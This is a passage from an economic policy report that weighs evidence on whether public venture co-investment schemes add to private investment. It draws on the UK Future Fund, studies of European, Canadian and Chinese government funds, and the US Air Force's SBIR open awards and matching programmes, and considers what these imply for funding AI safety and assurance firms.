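For the same reason, the scheme's losses don't show whether its deals would have happened anyway. By March 2025 the government had put in £1.14 billion and had £737 million in remaining value and receipts, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Taxpayers Lose £400 Million on Covid Startup Rescue Fund* (2025). Quinn reports that 340 recipients folded. Some may have lasted two years longer because of their loans, in which case the money had an effect, even if it wasn't worth paying for. Others might have raised the same amount privately without them and failed just as soon.

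The survey and the matched results are hard to reconcile. If 70% of recipients would have closed without the loans, only 30% would have survived, yet 97% of the matched firms were still active without loans from the scheme. The periods differ, since the survey allowed for closures up to three years later. Even so, for both results to be right, the recipients would have to have been in far worse condition than companies that looked almost the same in the database. That was probably true of a few recipients, but it is hard to believe of most.

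The matched study also left out more than half of the recipients, including some exceptionally fast-growing ones that had no close match. This matters because a few companies usually produce most of the returns in venture investment. The British Business Bank later reported that a small group of software and IT recipients had grown eight times as fast as the average.

The British Business Bank compared recipients' fundraising with that of smaller businesses across the whole equity market when it announced the third-year results. Recipients did better between 2021 and 2023 and about the same in 2024. The choice of benchmark can make a big difference. In 2021, fundraising by the wider group in Beauhurst had doubled, while fundraising by the matched firms had risen by only half. According to the announcement, recipients' median turnover growth was 22.5% in 2023 and 21.5% in 2024, and their employment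 fell in both years. It gives no benchmark for these figures, so nobody can tell how much of either change the scheme caused.

The Future Fund probably helped its recipients raise more money in 2021. The matched evidence does not support the claim that the fund saved most of them from closure.

### Cut-offs and lotteries

A funding cut-off can help an evaluator account for differences between firms that nobody recorded. Suppose a scheme scores applications out of 100 and funds every firm that gets at least 70. A firm that scores 71 and a firm that scores 69 have much the same prospects, since a different assessor could have reversed their scores. If 60% of the firms just above the cut-off have raised private money two years later, compared with 45% of those just below it, the gap of 15 percentage points is an estimate of the public money's effect. Comparing all the funded firms with all the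 rejected ones might show 70% against 30%, but much of that gap would reflect differences in the quality that the assessors were looking for.

In this method, called regression discontinuity, the evaluator plots the outcome against the score, fits a line on each side of the cut-off, and measures the gap between the two lines at the cut-off. Economists have used it to study the US Air Force's start-up programme.

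The method fails if firms can choose which side of the cut-off they land on. When Future Fund: Breakthrough had its £30 million minimum, an evaluator might have compared companies raising £29 million with those raising £31 million. But a company that planned to raise £29 million could have asked for £30 million instead, and the companies willing to do so might have been more ambitious. A cluster of rounds at exactly £30 million would be a sign of this.

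The Bank's decision to lower the minimum offers a better comparison. It made companies planning rounds of £20 million to £30 million eligible, but not those planning slightly smaller rounds. If fundraising then improved more in the newly eligible group, the scheme would be a likely cause, unless something else had changed for companies of that size at the same time. With so few investments, though, an evaluator could detect only a very large effect.

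Small samples are a general problem for cut-off studies, because these studies compare only firms that scored close to the cut-off. With 50 firms on each side, the 15-point gap in the example has a margin of error of about 19 points, so the true effect could be zero. Having 500 firms on each side would shrink the margin to about 6 points, but few co-investment funds will ever have 1,000 applicants near their cut-off.

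A cut-off study also measures the effect only on borderline firms. Top-scoring applicants may already have private offers, so the share of their deals that would have happened anyway could be much higher than the study's estimate. Borderline firms are still the relevant group for a government deciding whether to make a scheme slightly larger or smaller.

A lottery avoids this limit. If 200 eligible firms apply and there is money for 100, officials can draw the winners at random. Any initial differences between the two groups in cash and determination, as well as in sector and size, will then be due to chance. Officials may not like leaving investments to luck, and a private investor won't want to sign a deal that depends on a draw. One compromise is to fund the strongest applicants, reject the weakest and hold a lottery among the rest before any of them negotiates with investors.

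Many public funds choose companies through negotiation and never score them, but an evaluator might be able to use committee votes instead of scores. If a committee of five decides by majority, the evaluator could compare companies approved by three votes to two with those rejected by the same margin, although collecting enough of these close cases could take many years.

Even a lottery can mislead if money moves between the firms being compared. Suppose a winner and a loser would each have raised £5 million from private investors, but public backing persuades one investor to move £1 million from the loser to the winner. The winner then raises £6 million and the loser £4 million. The evaluator sees a gain of £2 million, but total private investment hasn't changed. The risk is greatest in a small field where the same few investors see every company, as may be true of AI assurance in a country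 like Britain.

### The 2026 subsidy review

In March 2026 the Subsidy Advice Unit, part of Britain's competition regulator, scrutinised the Bank's methods. The government planned to increase the Bank's financial capacity by two-thirds, to £25.6 billion. The Department for Business and Trade had to assess whether this complied with subsidy law, and the unit reviewed that assessment. The unit's advice is not binding, and it did not judge whether the subsidy should go ahead.

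The Subsidy Advice Unit's *Report on the proposed subsidy to the British Business Bank* (2026) accepted that the department had explained in general terms how the Bank tries to make its investments additional. But it asked for more detail on how the Bank tests for additionality in individual programmes, and suggested that the department consider how much of those programmes' past activity had not been additional.

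The department's own evidence shows why this was a fair request. It cited an evaluation which found that more than two-thirds of the Bank's Start Up Loans would not have been made by mainstream lenders, which leaves up to a third that might have been. It also cited annual increases of 76% in turnover and 46% in employment at companies backed by the Bank's Enterprise Capital Funds. Investors choose companies they expect to grow, so this growth is weak evidence of additionality unless similar companies without the money grew more slowly. In another programme, half of the lending funds the Bank supported would not have found other capital, according to the British Business Bank's *Debt Funds Evaluation report 2025* (2025), but presumably some of the other half would have.

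The department also argued that the Bank avoids crowding out private investors by investing on the same terms as them where it can. Equal terms stop the Bank from undercutting other investors on price, but they don't show that a deal wouldn't have happened without the Bank. They also can't help a project whose only problem is that it pays investors too little, as the earlier cost-and-benefit model showed. The Subsidy Advice Unit wanted the department to consider which private lenders and funds the Bank was most likely to displace.

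### Measuring a change in what firms develop

None of this evidence shows whether the funding changed what companies worked on. RSM's second-year study measured outcomes including turnover, employment, fundraising, survival, exports, profits and the inclusion of women. Research spending is the closest measure, but a company can double its research budget and keep working on the same product. The first-year finding that 85% of recipients had done research and development since getting the money is even less informative, since many would have done it anyway.

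To measure steering, an evaluator needs to know what each firm planned to build before it learned whether it would get the money. The fund can ask on the application form, but applicants will describe whatever plans they think it wants to hear, so private plans already shown to investors would be more reliable. The evaluator also needs a record of what the firm then built, from product releases, patents, job advertisements and the time that engineers spent on each project. The evaluator needs the same records for firms that the fund turned down, which have little reason to cooperate unless the scheme makes cooperation a condition of applying.

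Someone also has to sort the work into categories, preferably without knowing which firms got the money. RSM used descriptive labels from Beauhurst, which it calls "buzzwords", when it matched companies. Comparing a company's labels before and after an investment would be a quick way to look for changes in direction, but it would work poorly for AI safety because firms can easily relabel their products. Records of how engineers spend their time, or tests of the product itself, would be harder to fake.

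With such data, an evaluator could estimate how much of a rise in safety work was due to public money. Suppose firms on both sides of the funding cut-off planned to spend 20% of their engineers' time on safety testing. Three years later, the funded firms spend 35% and the rejected firms 30%. The funded firms' share is 15 percentage points higher than planned, but the public money caused only 5 points of that rise. The other 10 would have happened anyway, perhaps because customers had begun to ask for testing.

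Suppose the typical funded firm has 40 engineers and the typical rejected firm has 20. The funded firm has the equivalent of 14 engineers on safety testing and the rejected firm has 6, a difference of 8. If the funded firm had grown to 40 engineers but kept the rejected firm's share of 30%, it would have had 12 on safety testing. So 6 of the 8 extra engineers come from growth and 2 from a change in direction. A government that only wants more safety testing may not mind which it gets, but the two have different causes. A scheme that relies on growth will also pay for the 26 engineers working on something else.

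## Does government venture money add to private investment?

Country-level studies can draw on thousands of deals, far more than any single scheme provides. But they can rarely use a funding cut-off or a lottery, and most measure how well backed companies performed rather than whether public money increased investment. Their results also conflict. Across 25 countries, more government money was associated with more venture investment overall. In Canada, a tax-favoured scheme appears to have reduced the total amount of venture capital.

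### Evidence that public money adds to private money

Brander, Du and Hellmann (2010), in *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital*, followed 21,852 firms in 25 countries that first received venture capital between 2000 and 2008. About 9% had some government backing, from either a state-owned fund or a private fund that the state subsidised or invested in. The researchers counted a firm as a success if it listed on a stock market or another company bought it, unless they knew the price was less than investors had put in. By that measure, 18.9% of the firms with government backing succeeded, compared with 15.3% of the others.

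The average hides large differences between deals. After adjusting for country, year, industry and the investors' experience, the researchers found this pattern:

| Government share of a firm's venture funding | Success rate compared with purely private funding |
|---|---|
| Less than a third | Higher |
| One to two thirds | About the same |
| More than two thirds, but not all | Lower |
| All | About the same |

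The bottom row doesn't fit the explanation that government money helps in small amounts and harms in large ones. Perhaps a public fund supplies most of a mixed round when private investors have examined the company and offered little. In that case, the poor results in the third row would reflect the private investors' doubts rather than anything the public fund did.

Brander and his co-authors dealt with this kind of selection by using the availability of government money in each country and year. A firm that looks for investors when public funds are plentiful is more likely to get public money, whatever its quality. The pattern still held in this test. But governments may choose to be more active in some markets than in others, and the researchers acknowledged that their method can't correct for that.

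A successful sale or listing doesn't show that anyone invested more. In the published version of the study, Brander, Du and Hellmann (2015) found that firms with both public and private backers raised more than firms with only private ones, and much more than firms with only public ones. Markets with more government funding also had more venture-backed firms and more venture money per firm. If each public pound had simply replaced a private one, neither figure would have been higher. But this pattern could also arise because a country with many good start-ups attracts private investors and gives its government a reason to set up a fund.

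The two versions explain the successes differently. In the 2010 draft, firms with a small public share still did better after the researchers controlled for how much money each firm raised. The 2015 article attributes the advantage of mixed funding largely to the extra money. If the later explanation is right, public investors helped mainly by adding money, which the firms might have been able to raise privately.

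*What is the role of Government Venture Capital*, an OECD study by Berger, Dechezleprêtre and Fadic (2024), found that government-backed firms were riskier than privately backed ones, raised less follow-on funding and produced less innovation. But when a government fund invested alongside a private one, the firms did about as well on innovation and exits as those with only private backers. This may be because the private partner improved the companies, or because it joined only the better deals.

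Bai and colleagues examined why so many governments require a private partner. Their model includes both the investor's help described earlier and officials who use public investments for their own ends, such as jobs for relatives or a politician's pet project. In the model, these officials back weaker projects and more often invest alone. The model therefore predicts more private involvement where investors' help matters most, where a suitable investor is easy to find, and where government is less corrupt.

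The 755 programmes fit these predictions. Private involvement was greater in programmes for early-stage firms and in countries with larger venture markets or higher scores for the rule of law and government effectiveness. Judging co-investment by comparing programmes across countries is therefore risky, because programmes that require it are more common in well-governed countries with plenty of private capital, where start-ups would probably do better anyway.

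Bai and colleagues found that after a country introduced a funding programme, its residents filed more US patents, including more that were later heavily cited, and the number of first-time applicants rose. The increase appeared roughly three years after the programme began, with no significant trend beforehand. The programmes may well have caused it, but a government that starts a venture programme may also raise research spending or cut taxes on new firms, which could explain some of the increase. Patent counts also don't measure how much private investors put in.

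### Evidence of displacement

The strongest evidence of crowding out comes from Canada's labour-sponsored funds. Individuals who invested in these funds received tax breaks on contributions of up to C$5,000, as Cumming and MacIntosh explain in *Comparative Venture Capital Governance*. Private venture funds raised their money from institutions, which received no such tax breaks.

In *Crowding out private equity*, Cumming and MacIntosh (2006) analysed the Canadian market from 1977 to 2001, controlling for the stock market, interest rates and economic growth. They found that the labour-sponsored funds had probably displaced so much private money that the country's total pool of venture capital shrank, although enlarging it was a key goal of the programmes.

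A subsidised fund can displace more money than it invests because it raises the price of deals. Suppose a tax credit refunds 30% of an individual's investment. Someone who puts $1,000 into the fund breaks even if it returns $700, so the fund can pay up to 43% more than a private rival for the same shares. A private fund that expects to lose the best deals, or to overpay for them, may decide not to operate in the country. The country then also loses the investments that the private fund would have made in companies the subsidised fund would not have wanted. *The Changing Latitude*, another study of the labour-sponsored funds, adds that they faced further pressure because they had to invest their cheap capital within a tight time frame.

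Investment Executive reported that an industry association objected, citing a study showing that labour-sponsored funds had outperformed institutional venture funds over ten years. But a fund can earn good returns and still displace other investors. *A Drop in an Empty Pond* (Cumming, Johan and MacIntosh, 2016) again found crowding out in similar regressions on data up to 2011. *Government Sponsored versus Private Venture Capital* (Brander, Egan and Hellmann, 2008) also found signs of it in Canada, though it called the evidence suggestive. Ontario and the federal government have since moved to investing through private fund managers, without tax subsidies for individuals.

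Tax credits seem to have had mixed effects in the United States too. Rittenberg, writing for the innovation-policy organisation SSTI, summarises a study of states that introduced credits for investors. The reputable venture funds that remained in those states made smaller deals with fewer co-investors, and the companies they backed tended to need another round sooner. Some founders may therefore have spent more time raising money. The same funds appeared more willing to back inexperienced founders, which may be what a state wants. Total investment may not have fallen, because companies may have raised more rounds, but the smaller rounds are evidence against the assumption that a credit simply adds money to rounds that investors had already planned.

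In both countries, anyone who made a qualifying investment got the subsidy, without officials choosing the companies. A public fund that takes small stakes in a few selected firms is much less able to raise prices across a market. The Canadian result is less relevant to such a fund than to what might happen if a government offered a generous tax break for investing in anything called AI safety.

### Well-chosen investments that may have added nothing

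*The performance of government-backed venture capital investments* (2025) covers more than 20,000 European deals between 2000 and 2018. Companies did worse when a public fund invested in them directly than when all their investors were private, but they did better when the public money came through a private fund.

An earlier version, *Government-backed venture capital investments and performance of companies* (Christopoulos, Köppl and Köppl-Turyna, 2022), found that companies with direct public backing had about 11% fewer funding rounds. Companies whose private backers had money from the European Investment Fund (EIF), an EU body that invests in venture funds, had about 11% more. But the EIF had invested in the best-connected private funds, those at the centre of the network of investors who do deals together. Adjusting for those connections reduced the EIF advantage to about 6%, and among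 the best-connected investors it was no longer statistically significant. The 2025 article concludes that indirect public investors picked good funds but added no value beyond that.

This conclusion is about how each company performed. The study can't rule out that the EIF's money let a good fund grow larger and back more companies that performed as well as its other investments.

Other research on the EIF is more favourable. In *Industrial Policy via Venture Capital*, Aragoneses and Saxena (2025) found that companies with EIF-backed investors raised more money than other European start-ups, close to American levels. After investment, they grew about as fast as other venture-backed companies, and the effects were strongest among young firms. In a separate summary of the project, Saxena and Aragoneses report that the money attracted private co-investment rather than crowding it out. The larger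 rounds are consistent with that, but they would also occur if the EIF chose funds that already made large investments. Adjusting for a company's age, sector and region wouldn't remove that difference between funds.

As with the Future Fund, direct public funds may have performed poorly only because they backed companies that private investors had refused, so their weak results do not show that they are useless either. The draft contains some evidence against this explanation, since sales at the publicly backed companies had been growing about as fast as at the other companies before the deals and slowed more afterwards. But past sales are a poor guide to the prospects of a start-up with few customers. One direct fund, Germany's High-Tech Gründerfonds, did much better than the rest, which Christopoulos and colleagues attribute to its clear investment rules and its obligation to co-invest.

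Development finance institutions, government-backed bodies that invest to promote economic development, have a similar problem. *Do Development Financial Institutions Create Impact through Venture Capital Investments?* (Andonov, Li and Smeets, 2025) covers 33,106 deals that 344 of these institutions helped finance between 1995 and 2021, mostly through private funds. Although the institutions exist partly to take risks that others avoid, they were less likely than conventional investors to back early-stage companies or new fund managers, and they didn't favour high-tech industries.

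Companies backed by development institutions grew at about the same rate as matched companies with conventional investors, both before and after the investment. Later, they attracted more money from other development institutions and less from conventional investors, the opposite of crowding in. Perhaps private investors assumed that a company with a public backer had been unable to find anyone else. The results were better when the institutions chose companies themselves. They backed more early-stage and high-tech firms, and more commercial money followed. But only a few institutions have the staff and expertise to do this, so the advantage may come from the quality of those institutions.

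### China's government AI funds

China offers the most direct evidence on AI companies. Its national and local governments run venture funds that invest both in companies and in other funds. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) traces the holdings of 1,863 government funds through as many as four layers of ownership. Between 2000 and 2023, these funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI firms. The category is broad, because the researchers identified AI firms by searching business registrations for terms such as "robotics", "automation" and "big data".

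AI is a national priority in China, but government funds put only slightly more of their money into it than private funds did, 23% compared with 21%. The bigger differences were in location and in the choice of firms. Private funds cluster in the richer coastal provinces, while government funds are spread more evenly. Restrictions on movement within China prevent some founders from going to where the investors are, so a good firm in a poor inland province may never meet one. (A founder in Leeds who can't find an investor there can take the train to London.)

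The researchers judged how promising each firm had looked by counting the AI software it had produced before it received any venture money. Firms chosen by private funds had produced about three times as much as those chosen by government funds. After the investment, the government-backed firms grew faster. Their software output had risen by about 500% by the end of 2023, more than that of privately backed firms.

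Growth rates favor firms that start small. A firm that goes from 2 products to 12 grows by 500%, while one that goes from 6 to 30 grows by 400% but adds more than twice as many products. The privately backed firms did have the larger total output at the end. Even so, the government-backed firms produced much more than firms with no venture money, which is hard to explain if officials were mainly wasting money or rewarding friends.

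It is less clear that the investment caused the growth. Firms backed by a government fund in their own region had looked no better beforehand than firms backed by one elsewhere, but they later produced significantly more software. Beraja and colleagues think that local funds had information about these firms that wasn't in the data. If so, officials were choosing firms that were already likely to grow, and some of the growth would have happened without the investment. A count of software products also can't show whether the money changed the kind of AI a firm developed.

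The government invested first in about 71% of the 4,115 AI firms that had both government and private venture investors. Private investors were much more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the company directly than when the public money had come through another fund. The difference was greatest for companies that had produced little software.

One would expect this if public backing certified a company's quality. The company has the same cash whichever route the money took, so a private investor who cared only about cash would have no reason to prefer one route. An investor looking for signs of quality would care who had chosen to back the company, especially when there was little other evidence to go on.

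But the order doesn't prove that the first investment led to the second. Government funds may invest at an earlier stage, so a private fund that specialises in later rounds would come second even if it didn't know about the public stake. The 71% also leaves out the 5,508 government-backed AI firms, 57% of the total, that had no recorded private investor.

The difference between direct and indirect investments has another possible explanation. Officials may examine a company more carefully when they choose it themselves, and so choose better companies. Private investors who later did their own research would then prefer those companies even if they ignored the officials' opinion. This would matter most among companies with short records, where careful research turns up the most.

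Private investors might also be following political favour. In China, a company's prospects depend heavily on government policy, and a public stake may suggest that helpful rules or government contracts are coming. Beraja and colleagues suggest that officials may be good at finding firms that suit future policy, and accept that connections and corruption may have drawn in some private investors. A British fund with no say over regulation or purchasing couldn't give investors the same information about future policy, however well it chose companies.

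Beraja and colleagues had no funding cut-off that would let them separate the effect of the government's stake from the way funds selected firms, and they warn against drawing general lessons. Many countries lack the barriers that create a role for government funds in China, and even there, nobody has yet shown that the benefits justify the cost.

### Fund managers who avoid government money

Crowding in requires private investors who are willing to work with the government. Colonnelli, Li and Liu tested this in the Chinese field experiment that pointed to political interference as the main drawback of government investors. They showed private fund managers invented profiles of potential investors in their funds, with randomly varied characteristics. The managers had reason to answer honestly because the researchers would use their ratings to match them with real investors. On average, the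 managers gave lower ratings to investors with government ties, and the best-performing managers disliked those ties most. Because the characteristics were random, other differences between public and private investors can't explain the result.

If the best managers stay away, a government has to work with weaker ones. Aragoneses and Saxena suggest that this may be why direct public involvement in venture capital has often produced poor results.

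The experiment is consistent with the finding that private money follows government money into Chinese AI firms, because a manager can regard a public stake in a start-up as useful information and still not want officials among the investors in their own fund. The experiment is harder to reconcile with the European evidence, since the EIF's money went to the best-connected funds. The most likely reason for the difference is that the EIF leaves the choice of companies to the private managers, whereas in a typical Chinese government fund a public agency makes the investment decisions and can veto deals.

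This creates a problem for a government that wants to steer firms towards safety work. Vetoes and conditions are among its main ways to influence what firms build, but the best managers want to avoid them. A public fund that promises not to interfere will find better partners but have less influence over them.

### Why the findings conflict

"Government venture capital" covers schemes that have little in common. *Governmental venture capital policies are not all alike* (Testa, Quas and Compañó, 2024) catalogued 392 programmes in 11 European countries, which together supplied about 31% of venture investment there between 2007 and 2021. The programmes differ in their budgets, in the regions and industries they cover, in whether they invest directly or through private managers, and in whether they require a private partner. Testa and colleagues argue that these differences may explain the conflicting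 results, but they didn't test this.

Results seem to depend on who selects the companies, but the evidence is mixed. In the international study by Brander and colleagues, small public stakes improved results when the money came through privately owned funds with government support, but not when it came from state-owned funds. Christopoulos and colleagues cite research by Grilli and Murtinu in which joint public and private investments raised sales growth only when a private investor led. But Andonov and colleagues found that development finance institutions did better when they chose companies themselves than when they invested through funds. The European studies instead compared public investors with private ones. A capable public investor may do better than the fund managers willing to take its money, but not as well as the best private investors.

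Whether public funds add to private investment also depends heavily on how much private capital is nearby. A public fund in a Chinese province with almost no private investors has few to displace, whereas the Canadian funds were competing with private funds for the same deals.

Researchers who study individual firms can also reach a different answer from those who study the whole market. Suppose a private fund plans to invest £5 million in company A, but a public fund invests that amount first. The private fund then puts its £5 million into company B, which would otherwise have raised nothing. Company A has the same amount of money as it would have had anyway, so researchers who looked only at company A would find no additionality. But total investment has risen by £5 million, and the extra money went to company B, which the public fund never backed.

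Government-supported funds can also help the companies they back while reducing private investment in the market as a whole, and Canada may be an example. Brander and his co-authors counted Canada's labour-sponsored funds among the government-supported private funds, the group whose small stakes were associated with better results. Companies may therefore have benefited from having such a fund as an investor while the funds as a group were driving private money out of the country. The two findings are compatible because one concerns the backed companies and the other concerns the whole market.

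The starting date of the data can also affect the result. If a public fund drove out private investors in its first five years, a study that begins in year six will find a small but stable private market and no sign of displacement. The Canadian data go back to 1977, but every firm in the international study raised its first venture money in 2000 or later, when many government programmes had already been running for years.

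### AI firms when private capital is plentiful

Investors are competing to fund AI security companies in the United States, so results from boom years are the most relevant. Brander and colleagues called a country's market "hot" in years when its firms raised more venture money than the country's average. The government's share of backed firms was smaller in hot markets (7.4%) than in cold ones (11.2%). Firms that got most but not all of their money from the government did significantly worse than privately backed firms only if they had raised their first round in a hot market. Firms that got a smaller share of their money from the government did better than privately backed firms in both kinds of market, and the advantage was larger in hot ones.

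One explanation is that companies end up with a majority public stake for different reasons in slumps and booms. In a slump, a good company may turn to the government because private funds have stopped investing. In a boom, when investors are looking for companies to fund, one that still needs the government for most of its money has probably been turned down by many of them. Some of those investors will have been wrong, but a public fund would need to know more than they did to tell which rejections were mistakes.

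A national boom can also leave particular kinds of work short of money. The United States would count as a hot market on a country-wide average even if nobody there wanted to fund independent tests of AI models. None of these studies separates AI safety tooling or assurance from other software, so they can't show how far their results apply to that work.

Certification probably helps companies least when investors already want them. In China, the type of government backing made less difference to private investors when a company had plenty of software to show. An AI security firm with paying customers and two offers from private investors has better evidence of its quality than a public fund could provide. A new testing company might gain more, particularly if investors can't judge its methods and the public fund has experts who can.

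The case for backing younger firms is also stronger where private finance works fairly well. In a model that Aragoneses and Saxena fitted to European data, moving a fixed public budget towards early-stage companies raised productivity by about as much as a larger, more expensive programme. (Where finance works badly, the model supports backing more mature firms.) The EIF has instead leaned towards later rounds, because its officials believe the remaining gaps are there.

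In a boom, a public fund would get the best record by taking a small share of each round and letting private investors supply the rest. But those are the rounds that private investors could most easily have filled without public money.

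## What did the US Air Force's start-up programme show about direction and matching?

In 2018 the US Air Force began running two kinds of small research award side by side. For one, it specified the technology it wanted, and for the other, it let firms propose their own. Officials scored applications for both in the same way and funded those above a cut-off, so researchers could estimate the effect of each kind of award, which was not possible in the country-level studies. The Air Force then began offering to match outside money that winners raised, giving researchers a first chance to test matching too.

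The Air Force makes these awards through the Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR), which American federal agencies use to pay small firms for research. The awards are not co-investment in the strict sense, because the Air Force takes no shares and pays under a contract after the firm reaches agreed milestones. But many winners also raise venture capital, and the larger follow-on awards require outside money.

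### Open and specified awards

In a specified competition (the Air Force calls it "conventional"), officials describe what they want in detail. In one, they asked for an affordable, durable coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. In an open competition, a firm proposes any technology that might be useful, usually something it is already developing for civilian customers, and tries to show that some part of the Air Force might buy it. Winners of either kind first receive a Phase 1 award for a feasibility study, which was about $50,000 for three months' work in an open competition and $150,000 for nine months' work in a specified one. They can then apply for a Phase 2 award of $300,000 to $2 million to build a prototype.

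Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, compared firms just above and just below the cut-off in each kind of competition. (Howell and colleagues published the final version in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2025. One of the four, Jason Rathje, worked for the Air Force.)

Independent government evaluators scored each application on its technology, its team and its commercial prospects. Officials added up the scores and funded as many of the top applicants as the budget allowed. The firms never learned their scores. An evaluator would have had trouble getting a favourite funded, because the others often disagreed. 81% of applicants had at least one sub-score that overlapped with those on the other side of the cut-off. Applicants also did not bunch just above the cut-off.

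The main sample consists of 2,283 firms that applied for the first time between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. Of these, 1,227 entered specified competitions, which typically drew about 14 proposals and funded one in six. The other 1,056 entered open competitions, which were far larger and funded almost half of the proposals. Howell and colleagues followed the firms until January 2023, at least three years after the last award.

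| Outcome | Share of all firms in the sample | Effect of an open award (percentage points) | Effect of a specified award (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside SBIR | 16.6% | +11.4 | −8.6 |
| Venture investment | 9.2% | +11.8 | −0.6 |
| Patent | 11.2% | +8.9 | −8.7 |
| Patent drawing on an unusually wide range of earlier work | 3.6% | +7.0 | −1.4 |
| Repeat SBIR awards | 3.1% | −0.7 | +9.3 |

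The gap between open and specified awards is statistically significant at the 5% level in the first four rows. For specified awards alone, the estimates for contracts and venture investment are indistinguishable from zero, and those for patents and repeat awards are only weakly significant. An open award might have raised the chance of a military contract by anywhere from 2 to 21 percentage points. With all 21,365 proposals in the data included, going back to 2003, the estimated effect of open awards on contracts falls to about 7 points, while the effects on venture investment and patents barely change.

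The last row of the table matters because officials had worried for years about "SBIR mills", companies that depend on repeated research awards and never sell much to anyone. A specified award made a firm more likely to win further awards but no more likely to sell to the armed forces. Open awards did not make further awards more likely, though the open competitions were new and a firm needs time to build up a series of awards.

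### Why a $50,000 award could matter so much

A $50,000 award raised a firm's chance of getting venture capital by 12 percentage points, which is surprising because a seed round is worth a million dollars or more. Howell and colleagues think the cash is the least important reason for the effect. The Air Force might become a very large customer, and a firm that has spent three months showing how its product could serve the military can show investors that evidence. About half of the winners' later contracts came from other parts of the armed forces, so the evidence seems to have persuaded people who had no part in the original decision. This resembles certification, except that the firm has to do some work to earn it.

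Some investors may also have backed Phase 1 winners because they expected them to win Phase 2 awards, which averaged about $830,000. About half of all Phase 2 applicants won, but every applicant that had raised venture capital in the year after Phase 1 won. An investor who knew this could expect more public money to follow their investment.

Anduril is the programme's preferred example of success. Its first government contract was an open award in 2019, and by the end of 2023 it had won at least $756 million in military contracts. But it is a poor example of additionality, because a well-connected defence start-up with venture backing could probably have entered government contracting without the programme.

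### Did the open competitions just attract better firms?

Nearly 10% of applicants for open awards had already raised venture capital, compared with 2% of applicants for specified awards. Open applicants were also more likely to be based in San Francisco, Boston or New York. These differences can't have produced a false effect for open awards, because the researchers compared open winners with open losers. But if open awards worked only because start-ups applied for them, an agency could keep its detailed specifications and recruit more start-ups.

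To test this, Howell and colleagues first adjusted for each firm's age, size and technology, which barely changed the results. They also split the sample at the median age of four years. The advantage of open awards in winning military contracts was 29 points among older firms and 16 among younger ones, so young firms can't explain that result. Young firms may well explain the result for venture capital, where the advantage was 22 points among younger firms and close to zero among older ones.

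The researchers then compared the specified competitions by breadth. They used software to measure how much the proposals in each competition varied, reasoning that a narrow request gets similar answers. "Landing Gear Fatigue Model K Modification" was among the narrowest, and a request for a wearable device to detect chemical hazards was among the broadest. The effect of winning on a firm's chance of a patent was 7.4 points higher in the broadest third than in the rest. For venture investment, the difference was 0.9 points with a standard error of 1.0, so breadth may not have mattered there.

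Among 507 firms that had applied for a specified award before 2018 and later applied for an open one, winning the open award raised the chance of a military contract by 15 percentage points and of a patent by 11. The estimated effect on the chance of venture investment was 5.6 points and no longer statistically significant.

Finally, they estimated how much unrecorded differences between the firms could affect the results. If these differences mattered as much as the recorded ones, the advantage of open awards would fall by about half, from 20 points to 9.5 for contracts and from 12.4 points to 5.6 for venture investment.

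Openness itself probably helped firms win contracts and produce patents. The case is weaker for venture investment, the outcome closest to additionality. Much of the advantage there may depend on having young, ambitious companies among the applicants, and detailed specifications tend to deter them.

The open competitions also pushed firms to look for a customer inside the Air Force, involved less money and time, and had many more winners. The researchers found no sign that the number of winners mattered. But they couldn't separate the effect of letting firms choose a technology from the effect of pushing them to talk to a buyer, and the second might explain a good part of the results.

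### Did matching attract private money?

In the later open competitions, Phase 1 winners could apply for extra public money in Phase 2 to match what they had since raised from private investors or other parts of government. Of 647 firms at the Phase 2 stage, 21% applied for a private match and 14.5% got one. In an appendix, Howell and colleagues say this is, to their knowledge, the first opportunity to evaluate a programme that matches venture capital.

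Their test relies on timing. Firms in the 2018 competitions applied without any promise of a match, while firms in the 2019 competitions knew that one was available. If matching attracts investors, a Phase 1 award should have done more for venture investment in 2019. These are the estimates for investment within two years of the award decision:

| | Effect of winning on the chance of venture investment (percentage points) | Standard error |
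|---|---|---|
| Match offered (821 firms) | +7.8 | 6.4 |
| No match offered (235 firms) | +2.4 | 9.8 |
| Difference the offer made, from a combined model | −0.9 | 8.4 |

(The bottom row is not the top row minus the middle one, because the researchers estimated it separately on a larger set of applications.)

The estimate in the bottom row is too imprecise to show whether matching made a difference. With a standard error of 8.4, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −17 to +16. The data are consistent with an offer of matching either more than doubling the 12-point effect of an open award or eliminating it. A study would need roughly 30,000 applications to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points, which is more than the Air Force programme received in all the years covered by the data. Anything else that changed between 2018 and 2019, such as investors' interest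 in defence companies, would also affect the comparison.

In the body of the paper, Howell and colleagues go further and write that an open award significantly increased venture investment even without the possibility of a match. That claim can't be supported by the estimate for the competitions that offered no match, which is 2.4 points with a standard error of 9.8.

Another calculation comes closer to separating the award's effect from the match's. When venture investment is counted only if the government had not matched it, winning an open award still raised the chance of such investment by 9.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.7. If anything, this estimate is too low, since some of the firms that got a match would have raised money anyway. Most of the award's effect therefore didn't depend on a firm receiving a match, though the hope of one may still have drawn some investors.

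Even a precise version of this test would measure only whether the offer of a match made a Phase 1 award more attractive to investors. It would not measure what the matching money did for the firms that received it, which had by definition already found an investor or another government customer.

### The larger matching awards

The Air Force now matches outside money on a much larger scale. AFWERX, its innovation arm, runs two follow-on schemes for firms that have reached Phase 2, described in its *Strategic & Tactical Funding Increase Program*. A Tactical Funding Increase (TACFI) provides $375,000 to $2 million of SBIR money, which the firm must match with an equal amount from private investors or another government budget. A Strategic Funding Increase (STRATFI) provides $3 million to $15 million. For each SBIR dollar, the firm needs either two dollars from other government budgets, or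 one from government and two from private sources.

A STRATFI also needs a sponsor inside the military. AFWERX's *SBIR STTR Phase II Transition* (2026) requires a signature from the sponsoring organisation's head or deputy head, who must be a senior officer or civilian equivalent. So the firm has to satisfy both an investor and a military user with a budget.

AFWERX reports that it selected 158 firms for the two schemes in the 2024 programme year, with $583 million of SBIR money, $702 million from other government budgets and $619 million from private sources. In 2025 it selected 115 firms, with $499 million of SBIR money, $556 million from other government budgets and $768 million from private sources. The leverage ratio (private money divided by all public money) therefore rose from 0.48 to 0.73. In August 2026 Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the Space Force, announced a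 further round of STRATFI awards worth $562.5 million, of which $245 million was private.

These ratios are no better evidence than those of the British schemes, because the rules largely fix them in advance. Nobody appears to have published a causal evaluation of either scheme. STRATFI would be hard to evaluate this way because it has only about 30 winners a year.

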